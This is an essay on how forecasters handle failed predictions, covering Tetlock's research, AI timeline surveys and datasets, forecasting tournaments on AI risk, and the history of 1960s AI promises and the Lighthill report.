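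Some forecasters who quietly revise their predictions may therefore believe that they are repeating what they always said, though the revisions can look like concealment. The simplest remedy is to show them a written record of their forecasts. Tetlock found that asking experts to think carefully about the conditions at the time also moved their memories partway back towards their actual forecasts. But when he asked them to imagine alternative histories, they began to judge so many outcomes likely that their probabilities added up to well over 100%. Foxes made this error the most.

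### When a timing defence is sound

The timing defence, that an event is late but still coming, is often true. Many bridges and drugs have arrived late, and a person who gave up on every project that missed its first deadline would often be wrong. But forecasters who use this defence are asking listeners to keep believing in an event after its predicted date has passed, so it matters how confident they want listeners to remain.

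Suppose an analyst is 70% sure that a new kind of drug will work. She says that if it works, there is a 90% chance that patients will be able to buy it by 2020, and if it doesn't, nobody will ever sell it. When 2020 ends and the drug is not on sale, her belief that it works should fall from 70% to 19%. She now says that she was too hopeful about the pace, and that even a working drug had only a 40% chance of reaching patients by then. With that figure, her belief falls only to 58%. The timing defence keeps her belief 39 percentage points higher, entirely because she replaced 90% with 40% after she knew the result.

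She can justify the replacement with evidence about the pace that is independent of the missed date. Perhaps the drug passed its early trials, and the final trial began two years late because hospitals were slow to recruit patients. Anyone can check this, and it explains the delay without assuming that the drug works. If she can say only that the science is sound and the drug is a matter of time, she is offering her original belief as the explanation.

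If the analyst's timing defence is sound and hospitals do recruit slowly, her dates for other drugs that need similar trials are probably too early as well, and she should move them. If she moves only the date that has already passed, she doesn't seem to believe her own explanation. She should also give a new date and say what she expects to see before it, such as results from the final trial by 2022. Without a new date, no delay, however long, could show that her claim that the drug is coming is wrong.

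To guard against the double standard over near misses, the analyst can also ask whether she would accept the same excuse from someone whose drug she thought worthless. Many failed treatments had delayed trials and supporters who said success was a matter of time. If her explanation applies equally well to those treatments, it gives no reason to prefer her drug.

### Scored tournaments

The experts in Tetlock's early studies did not expect the public to see their individual scores. In later forecasting tournaments, he and his colleagues asked people for probabilities on questions with clear deadlines, let them change their answers as often as they liked, and scored them on the results. Pavel Atanasov, Tetlock and colleagues (2020) found that people who adjusted their forecasts in small steps were more accurate than those who didn't.

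Small, frequent updates suit questions with a deadline, because each day without the event is slight evidence that it won't happen in time. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening within a year, and thinks it equally likely at any time, her forecast should fall to 18.5% after one month without it, to about 11% after six months and to under 2% with a month to go. By the final day she has already made almost all of the correction, so she never has a large failure to explain. An expert who makes one prediction and returns to it five years later has to make the whole correction at once, in front of an interviewer.

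This does not prove that a tournament would change how a hedgehog forecasts. Good forecasters may make small revisions because they follow the news closely and think in probabilities, and a careless forecaster who copied the habit might adjust her numbers without making them more accurate. Tournaments also differ from ordinary work because participants know they will be scored, whereas an expert on television can usually expect that nobody will check.

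Accuracy scores also help little when the questions will not be settled for decades. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to human survival for specialists and generalist superforecasters, and rewarded them for sharing good arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views. The specialists remained more worried, above all about AI. Both groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, so scoring their near-term forecasts could not have shown which group was more accurate.

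### Agreeing in advance on what would change one's mind

The institute then ran a project to find events that would settle more of the argument. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, 22 people looked for questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would change their minds about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were specialists concerned about the risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

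The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned members who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had said. The two groups understood each other's arguments and could summarise them well.

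The question expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI system could do things like copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said such a finding would make them more worried, because they distrusted theoretical arguments and wanted a demonstration. Concerned participants said they would worry less if years of progress passed without one. The median pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart, and the researchers expected the answer to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%.

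That is an average over both possible answers, so it hides some larger changes. For at least half the people in each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. In the researchers' equivalent example, a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% might find a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The questions that mattered most to one group usually mattered much less to the other. The concerned participants cared about research on making AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics cared about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Many popular topics, including the near-term economic effects of AI, were weak tests for both groups.

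The remaining disagreement was mostly about the longer term. Both groups thought AI would very likely surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. If humans are still the main force after 2045, that will count against the concerned group's forecast, but the sceptics' date will still be about four centuries away.

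The participants behind the 5% figure did better in one respect than the experts Tetlock interviewed, because they said before the event how little it would change their forecasts. If a concerned participant told everyone in 2023 that she would barely change her forecast, she will not be inventing an excuse when she barely changes it in 2030. But people can also protect a theory in advance by declaring every available test unimportant. This concern is harder to dismiss because one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The researchers think the most likely reason is that trusted colleagues would do so only if they had learned something surprising, but a group whose members are all waiting for each other could keep its view for a long time.

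Scientists who have designed experiments with their opponents give a slightly more hopeful account. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those questioned reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. One objected that scientists' prior beliefs "are not relevant for science". Few gave up their original theory, though many better understood where it applied. These answers rely on people's memories of how open-minded they had been, and Tetlock's experts remembered themselves too favorably. The forecasts from 2023 will allow a stricter check because participants recorded both their beliefs and how much each answer should change them.

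## Counts of AI predictions and repeated surveys

People who distrust AI forecasts often say that human-level AI is always twenty years away. We can't tell from quotations whether this is true, because people remember and repeat the forecasts that failed. A fairer test requires a set of predictions collected without regard to how they turned out.

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected 257 predictions about AI for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They searched literature going back to 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed the 95 that predicted when AI with roughly human abilities would arrive.

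Predictors stated their forecasts in different forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's answer if a source reported several opinions. If a predictor dated only superintelligence or only some partial form of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged, since the list had about as many of one as of the other. He had to guess at phrases such as "within thirty years", which, if said in 2000, could mean 2015 as a range or 2030 as a deadline. Armstrong released the data in *AI timeline prediction data*, where he encouraged others to extract their own dates without looking at his. He also disclosed that the list included his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he no longer believed.

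The most common answer, given in 34 of the 95 predictions, was that AI was 16 to 25 years away. One popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too distant for anyone to prove her wrong during her career. Still, almost two thirds of the predictions fell outside that range, and Armstrong and Sotala found that gaps of fifty years between predictions were common.

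If each generation of forecasters expects the same wait, the predicted date moves one year later each year. But most of these predictions came from different people, so the pattern does not show that anyone postponed a predicted date. Two optimists who each made one prediction, in 1965 and 1995, would produce the same pattern as one person who kept moving her date.

Armstrong and Sotala also looked at the 15 predictions that had already failed. These had put AI about as many years away as the rest of the collection did. The two researchers took this similarity as a sign that newer forecasts might contain the same errors. The similarity is weak evidence, because a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date fell before then. A 1970 prediction that AI was a century away could not have been among the failures, however poor the reasoning behind it.

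### The spreadsheet error

The paper's most striking claim was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. About 34% of the experts and 39% of the non-experts had predicted a wait of 16 to 25 years. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts of AI, showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that this comparison rested on a misread spreadsheet. She had noticed that the public data didn't divide people into experts and non-experts.

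The spreadsheet had eight columns for how each person had arrived at a date. One of them, "expert authority", marked predictions that relied on expert judgement without further argument. 62 predictions had this mark and 33 did not, which matched the paper's numbers of experts and non-experts. An AI researcher who gave reasons for her date had therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions had counted as an expert. I. J. Good, Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups.

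Both authors accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictors by occupation and counted again. Here, "AGI researchers" means people who work specifically on general intelligence.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
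| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. AGI researchers chose dates in that range about twice as often as other AI researchers. This may be because they know more about the subject, or because people who think AGI is close are more likely to make a career of it. The collection can't show which explanation is right, since most of its predicted dates are still in the future.

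### Early dates, public dates and lifespans

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes an edited version of the collection with 65 predictions. The editors removed duplicates, summaries of whole surveys, and entries gathered in a biased way. They also removed predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart. This last step makes the count fairer by limiting the weight of people who predicted often, but it also removes most of the evidence about how individuals revised their dates.

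In the edited version, people who made predictions before 2000 expected about as long a wait as people who made them later. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the length of the predicted wait was 0.13. If everyone had predicted the same year, the wait would have shrunk as that year approached, and the correlation would have been strongly negative. So the predicted dates moved later across the field. But people made most of these predictions within twenty years of each other, which is a short period for testing a claim about seven decades.

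The six predictions from before 1980 all gave a wait shorter than the collection's median of 30 years. The probability of that happening by chance is one half to the sixth power, or 1.6%. AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism seems to come largely from these early predictions.

AI Impacts also used the collection to test the claim that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. If it were true, a 30-year-old would expect to wait about fifty years and a 65-year-old about fifteen, so age and expected wait would have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts found a correlation of -0.017, which is practically none. Armstrong and Sotala had tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live, and only 12 of the predicted dates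 fell within five years of the expected death.

These results rule out the law as Kelly meant it. They are weaker evidence against the looser idea that people prefer dates they will live to see. If a 30-year-old and a 50-year-old both say "twenty years", both expect to be alive then, even though their answers don't correlate with age.

AI Impacts then compared public statements with seven surveys of similar people. The survey dates tended to be roughly a decade later, although in about half of the surveys they were much the same as in the statements. The largest gap was 23 years, and the date from one survey of AGI researchers was two years earlier than in the statements. A likely reason the surveys were later overall is that people who expect a milestone surprisingly early have more reason to announce a date, while surveys also reach people who would never have volunteered a forecast.

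### What researchers thought in 1972

In the early 1970s, the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts (2015), they split into three groups of broadly similar size, which put human-level intelligence 20 years away, 50 years away or further off. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that almost none expected it in less than 20 years. Herbert Simon's prediction, and the one that *Life* attributed to Minsky, therefore did not represent well what the field believed by then.

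In January 2015, Grace noted in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of these answers had not yet turned out wrong. That share has since fallen, because the date predicted by the 50-year answers passed in 2022.

Michie wrote little about the poll's methods, and it isn't clear whether he ran it himself. The poll dates from sixteen years after the Dartmouth workshop, when researchers had seen how slow the work was, so it can't show what most of them believed when Simon made his forecast. But it covers about ten times as many people as the early public predictions. The original MIRI collection appears to have counted all 67 answers as a single entry, which gave each famous optimist as much weight as the whole poll.

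### Surveys of AI researchers since 2012

Researchers have polled their colleagues more often in recent years. Müller and Bostrom (2025) report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* that respondents to a poll from 2012 and 2013 gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts has run the longest series that repeats the same questions, with four surveys of researchers who have published at leading AI conferences.

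These surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance? (2017)*, each respondent gave three points on a forecast, such as the chance of HLMI by a certain year. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the survey's date. Some respondents instead forecast the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation.

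| Survey | People counted | 50% date for HLMI | Wait | 50% date for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

AI Impacts published its figures for December 2024 in September 2026. The figures here come from an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The article gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, while AI Impacts' own paper gives 2060.

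The predicted date for HLMI has not moved later in this series. If respondents in 2016 had been unsure of the rate of progress, and researchers had learned only that HLMI had not arrived by 2024, the wait should have grown from 45 years to 53 under the unknown-rate calculation, which would put the date at 2077. The actual answer was 35 years earlier than that. Unless the change came from a difference in who answered, researchers must have seen a good deal of evidence that progress was faster than they had thought.

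The series provides little evidence of how researchers respond when a predicted date passes, because none of its 50% dates has passed yet. The only HLMI forecast whose date has passed is the 10% chance that the 2016 respondents gave to its arrival within nine years. When 2025 ended without HLMI, their median should have moved only slightly, from the year in which their original curve reached 50% to the year in which it reached 55%.

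### Different people and different questions

A change between two surveys may mean that researchers changed their minds or that different researchers answered. Most of the change in the HLMI date came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when it moved 13 years earlier. The release of ChatGPT between those surveys is the obvious explanation, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that AI Impacts also widened its sample, from authors published at two venues to authors published at six. The questions stayed almost identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so a change of wording is an unlikely cause.

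The December 2024 sample also had weaknesses. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%, before removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey recruits from.

Asking the same people twice is the best way to tell whether forecasts changed because researchers changed their minds or because different researchers answered. A different team did this in 2019, with a survey of 296 researchers that included some who had answered in 2016. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the whole group's dates did not differ significantly from those of 2016, but the returning respondents moved their 50% date from 2062 to 2076, a delay of 14 years. By the same unknown-rate calculation, the three years between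 surveys would justify a delay of six years, to 2068, so the passage of time alone can't account for the change. People who agree to answer a second survey may be unusual, but this is the only direct evidence in these surveys of the same researchers changing their dates.

The 2019 respondents nevertheless expected many smaller milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel, sooner than researchers had in 2016. Many milestone dates moved earlier again in 2023, this time within a single year. Respondents that year saw at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI systems could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and at least a 50% chance that they could produce a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new one. These revisions suggest that the typical researcher had underestimated the pace of progress on narrower tasks. The evidence is indirect, though, because a revised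 date is still only an opinion until the milestone arrives.

The wording of the question affects the answers even more than the year of the survey does. In the latest survey, the 50% date for full automation was 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI. That gap is almost three times as large as the whole movement in the HLMI date since 2016. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, so the date for full automation should not be much later. The researchers who ran the survey could not say why the gap is so large. A different mix of respondents is unlikely to explain it, because AI Impacts' *FAQ* states that respondents get variants of the questions at random. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for full automation became 26 years later, while the date for HLMI became one year earlier. A journalist could therefore have reported either that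 AI was getting further away or that nothing had changed, depending on which question they used.

A single year also doesn't show how unsure the respondents are. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the questions about tasks and occupations and recommends reporting both a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

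A panel that keeps the same members avoids some of these problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project that tracks the forecasts of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), so the panel is broader than AI Impacts' sample of conference authors.

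Its eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

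The 2050 figure is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Someone who held both of the expert panel's median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so her unconditional median would be later. The comparable date from AI Impacts, 2042, is already unconditional. Comparing the two dates directly therefore understates how far apart the groups are, even before allowing for their different definitions.

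The institute itself misreported the answers to a question of this kind. It had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of progress, but its first report presented their answers as though they were the chances of each outcome. After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected the report and the post that announced it.

The panel's medians also hide strong disagreements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the panel's question about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are a few famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts gave this a chance of 81% or more, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. If AI solved one in time, the result would favour a forecaster who said 81% over one who said 30% by 2.7 to 1, and if it didn't, the result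 would favour the one who said 30% by about 3.7 to 1. Tracking such forecasters separately would show who had learned from the result, whereas the panel's median might hardly change.

### A date on Metaculus

Metaculus updates its forecasts continuously, so it shows in more detail how a predicted date moves as it approaches. One of its long-running questions asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear, as judged by a written list of tests. In August 2025, the forecasters' median was April 2027. In July 2026, it was August 2028. Over those 11 months, the predicted date moved 16 months later, and the remaining wait grew from about 20 months to 25.

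The predicted date moved later by more than the time that had passed, which isn't proof that the forecasters are fooling themselves, though sceptics might take it that way. A forecaster who was sure of a constant monthly chance would have moved her date by 11 months, keeping the wait at 20 months. One who was unsure of the rate, and had learned only that the system hadn't appeared, would have moved it by 22 months, to a wait of 31 months. The actual move was about halfway between the two.

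That doesn't prove the forecasters were reasoning well. Besides the system's absence, they had a year of new AI models and of arguments about what the tests require to consider. Some of this news should have brought the date closer and some may have pushed it back, and the median shows only the net effect.

The median can also move when no forecaster has changed their mind. Suppose five forecasters expect a milestone in 2026, 2027, 2028, 2031 and 2035, so the median is 2028. If two more join and predict 2033 and 2034, the median moves to 2031. About 1,800 people had forecast on the Metaculus question by July 2026, and they could join or stop updating at any time. To learn whether any of them revised a date because it was about to pass, and whether they admitted it, one would have to follow each person's forecasts and read what they wrote about them.

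## The 1960s promises and the Lighthill report

The founders of AI research left enough speeches, letters and reports to show what individual forecasters said before and after their predicted dates passed. In the usual account, they promised thinking machines within a few years, failed to deliver, and lost their funding after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report for a British research council. Techopedia dates the resulting "AI winter" to 1974–1980. Two parts of this account need separate checks: that the promises had failed by then, and that their failure caused the cuts.

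### The dated promises

Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) is the text of a speech Herbert Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. He wrote it with Allen Newell, his collaborator on some of the first AI programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes it at length, including four predictions for the next ten years. Simon based them on the speed of recent research, but warned that successful programs of the kind he had in mind were "still very few". One proved theorems in logic, another played a fair game of checkers, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music.

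Simon made further forecasts in his 1960 essay. In one, he expected machines to match the brain's abilities in solving problems and handling information "within the next decade". Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, quotes it in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). Marvin Minsky's 1967 forecast appears in an anonymous web history, *The Lighthill Report 1973*. The table also includes Simon's twenty-year forecast and the *Life* magazine quotation that Minsky disowned.

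| Forecast | Source | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | Simon and Newell, 1957 speech | November 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | The same speech | November 1967 | Lapsed; a program proved a long-standing conjecture in 1996 |
| Critics will accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | The same speech | November 1967 | No agreed test |
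| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or statements about programs | The same speech | November 1967 | Lapsed, though many psychologists adopted such models |
| Machines will match the brain at solving problems | Simon, 1960 essay | 1970 | Lapsed |
| Machines will be able to do any work a man can do | Simon, 1960 or 1965 | 1980 or 1985 | Lapsed |
| The problem of creating AI will be substantially solved "within a generation" | Minsky, 1967 | About 1992 to 1997 | Lapsed |
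| A machine will have the general intelligence of an average human | *Life*, 1970, quoting Minsky | 1973 to 1978 | Lapsed; Minsky denied saying it |

The chess prediction is the clearest case, and it came true almost thirty years late. The theorem prediction is harder to date. In 1996 a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about sixty years. But people had already stated the conjecture, so the program proved a theorem without discovering it, and a strict reader would count only a later success.

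The other two predictions from 1957 had no usable test. Simon told his audience that "a competent judge" already found the Illinois computer's music aesthetically interesting, so an optimist could have claimed success within weeks and a sceptic could always have asked for more critics. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full wording of the psychology prediction, which also allowed a theory to take the form of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs", and that could cover a great deal. Psychologists did start to describe the mind as a processor of information, but it would be generous to say that most of their theories took this form by 1967.

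When Lighthill finished his report in July 1972, only the four predictions from 1957 and Simon's ten-year forecast of 1960 had reached their deadlines. Simon's twenty-year forecast had at least eight years left, Minsky's forecast of a generation had about twenty, and the earliest date in the *Life* quotation was a year away. The anonymous history lists Minsky's 1967 forecast among the predictions that "had not been met" when Lighthill began work, but nobody could have expected it to be met by then. The field can't have lost its money in 1973 because the most famous promises of the period had expired, although people may already have stopped believing them.

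### What the forecasters said afterwards

Simon and Newell had to defend their predictions long before any deadline. In *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958), Richard Bellman, the mathematician who introduced dynamic programming, offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." He was presumably being sarcastic, since an optimist can always say that the machine is still coming. Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958) summarised his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and promised to answer each in turn.

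Forty years later, Simon still defended his predictions. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), the computer scientist William Rapaport asked him where the chess prediction had appeared. Simon gave him the reference and added that he considered the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that in an equivalent position he "would make them again, and for the same reasons", and joked that some people never seem to learn.

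The second claim in Simon's reply is easier to defend than the first. A forecast can be reasonable when someone makes it and still turn out wrong, so he could consistently say that anyone who knew what he knew in 1957 should have predicted the same. The first claim, that the predictions were successful, holds only if the ten-year limit didn't matter. Deep Blue had won the year before he wrote, and he seems to have counted that as a success. This is a timing defence, though he never admitted that the timing was off. He also didn't explain what had taken the extra thirty years, which someone who would reason the same way again should want to know.

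John McCarthy was more willing to admit mistakes, though he discussed other researchers' mistakes rather than his own. In his reply to Lighthill, *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* (1974), he complained that some researchers had designed a general scheme for intelligent behaviour, believed that every problem would fit it, and published dates on that basis. His examples were Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver (GPS) and PLANNER, a programming language from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). If the inventors had been right about their schemes, he wrote, they might have met their goals, "but regrettably they were mistaken". He asked future inventors to express their hopes more cautiously. His explanation can be checked, because a scheme that handles only some kinds of problem can't support a date for machines that handle them all.

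McCarthy had also bet £250 that a chess program would beat the chess master David Levy by 1978. McCarthy told readers that he would be disappointed to lose but "not extremely surprised". Levy won the bet. McCarthy refused to set a date for the rest of the field because he couldn't see how to name a year by which researchers had to solve its central problems.

Minsky blamed the way other researchers had worked. He had advised the makers of the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the computer HAL can talk, reason and see, and in 2001 he gave a talk on why no such machine existed. He returned to the subject in *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, a set of slides apparently from April 2008. He claimed that progress had been rapid until about 1980, but that most researchers then each settled on a single approach, such as formal logic or neural networks, and the field split into specialities.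 He also accused researchers of hiding the limitations of their methods "to keep one's Investors".

Minsky's reply is the kind that blames changed conditions. It is consistent with his 1967 forecast, since a slowdown after 1980 would have come about halfway through the generation he had allowed. But he hadn't made the forecast conditional on how researchers organised their work. His diagnosis has also aged badly in one respect. He cited the lack of any program that could tell a dog from a cat as proof of the field's failure, but within a decade neural networks, one of the single approaches he criticised, could do this reliably.

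### What Lighthill argued

Lighthill was an outsider to AI. He held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge and had made his name in the study of fluids. According to the introduction to his *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), the chairman of the Science Research Council, the main public funder of British university science, asked him for the report. An archived version of Wikipedia's *AI winter* attributes the request to the UK Parliament instead. The council, chaired by Brian Flowers, was receiving more and more applications for AI research and wanted an independent opinion. Lighthill spent about two months reading and writing to researchers, and he called the result a "highly personal view". According to the archives, he later claimed payment for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day.

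He divided the field into three categories:

| Category | What it covered | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: Advanced automation | Machines that replace people in particular tasks, such as reading print or working out chemical structures | Respectable progress, but less than people had hoped |
| B: Bridge, or building robots | Machines that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job, meant to link A and C | Deeply discouraging |
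| C: Computer-based studies of the central nervous system | Models that psychologists and biologists can test against data | Respectable progress, mainly in psychology |

Lighthill thought A and C were worthwhile but had little to do with each other. If nothing in B connected them, there was no such subject as artificial intelligence, and funders could leave A to engineers and C to biologists and psychologists.

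Lighthill singled out one general cause of the disappointments, which he called the combinatorial explosion. A robot that can choose among ten actions at every step has 100,000 possible five-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time, so faster computers help little. He argued that programs avoided this problem only when programmers supplied detailed human knowledge of one subject, as in DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules. He concluded that a general-purpose program was "as remote as ever". The arithmetic is correct, but it rules out only blind search, and his evidence that no general method existed was that nobody had found one in 25 years.

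Lighthill treated failed forecasts as evidence, though he quoted none of the old ones. Most researchers had told him that they entered the field with high hopes and were now disappointed. He also thought that the publicised claims had gone further than most of them had ever believed, which fits Michie's survey of 67 computer scientists. Some admitted that their early ideas had been naive, and Lighthill considered judging the field by its achievements alone, but he decided against it because other scientists were still making "wild predictions". In letters to him, some had suggested an all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000. The old failures therefore hurt the field mainly because new forecasts resembled them. Lighthill would have had less reason to bring up the past if everyone had admitted their mistakes as openly as some researchers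 did.

Lighthill's most notorious example was machine translation. He wrote that people had spent "enormous sums" on it for very little useful result. He thought handwriting recognition was out of reach, and reported that the best chess programs played like good club amateurs.

Lighthill also made his own forecasts for the next 25 years. Categories A and C would advance and grow closer to engineering and biology, B would lose prestige and then funding, and AI would break up as a single field. He agreed with the general opinion that researchers would not develop a general learning system with a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century. This last forecast proved correct. AI did divide into specialities, as Minsky later complained, but researchers kept calling the whole field AI and founded a US national association for it in 1979. Lighthill was still satisfied with his record. A magazine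 headed its 1986 interview with him "The development of AI has been very much as I forecast".

### The replies and the debate

The council published Lighthill's survey in 1973 with four commentaries (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, *Lighthill Report*, 1973). One commentator, the computer scientist Roger Needham, basically agreed with him. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, objected only that Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software.

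Donald Michie, whose laboratory at Edinburgh was the most important in Britain, was much angrier. He protested that Lighthill was unqualified, had worked too fast and had consulted too few AI researchers, especially abroad. These objections don't settle whether Lighthill's conclusions were right, but the one about speed was better than the others, because two months is a short time in which to assess a science. In *What is science for?* (2020), the historian Jon Agar describes an irony he found in the papers. In the mid-1960s Michie had drawn the field for the same council as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, studies of the brain at the other, and a bridge with a question mark on it between them. Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his categories from this picture, directly or indirectly.

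McCarthy rejected Lighthill's categories. He argued that AI studied the structure of information and of problem solving, whether the solver was a person or a machine. Playing chess, he wrote, seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that heuristics were devices for reducing it. Lighthill had praised conventional engineers for landing aircraft automatically. McCarthy replied that their systems relied on radio signals and a clear runway, and that landing on a dirt strip with cows on it would need AI. His reply is a good defense of AI as a real subject, but it doesn't answer the complaint about slow progress. He largely accepted that complaint, writing that the field had been "only moderately successful".

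Later in 1973 the BBC broadcast a debate on the motion that the general-purpose robot is a mirage. Lighthill spoke for the motion at the Royal Institution in London, and Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory opposed him. The debate was about whether such a machine was possible at all, so neither side had to explain a missed date.

### Who lost money in Britain

Agar's research in Lighthill's papers shows that the council gave Lighthill "a preliminary steer" before he wrote his report. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes the steer as quite a strong one. This evidence weakens the idea that Lighthill was an independent expert who examined AI, found the promises broken and so persuaded the funders to stop paying. If the council already had doubts, the report can't have started them, though it may have made them easier to act on.

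Haigh goes further, writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar's own summary of his findings is more cautious, and a steer falls short of a plan to justify the withdrawal. The published report can't settle the matter because Lighthill removed all his specific comments on British research before it appeared.

In November 1982, Lighthill wrote to John Kingman, who then ran the research council, claiming that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish because it allowed the university to reorganise the work while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Lighthill had an obvious interest in presenting the outcome as a success, but he was still describing a quarrel over one man and one laboratory rather than the closure of a field. The month before, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had advised the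 council to improve Edinburgh's staff and facilities significantly, so the laboratories there had survived but were probably short of money.

Local resentment is another possible cause. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, wrote that AI's publicity and its light teaching load "attracted hostility from other departments" with many students to teach. Publicity includes bold forecasts, so the promises may have done harm by annoying people, regardless of the dates predicted.

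Agar's main explanation is that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. As early as 1962, he told applied mathematicians that a successful school needed close contact with the places that used its work. Given this conviction, he would have disliked category B even if its researchers had never predicted anything. This explanation fits his objections to robots that stacked toy blocks well, but it doesn't account for the pages he spent on disappointed hopes, which he must have expected to carry weight with the council.

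### The money in the United States

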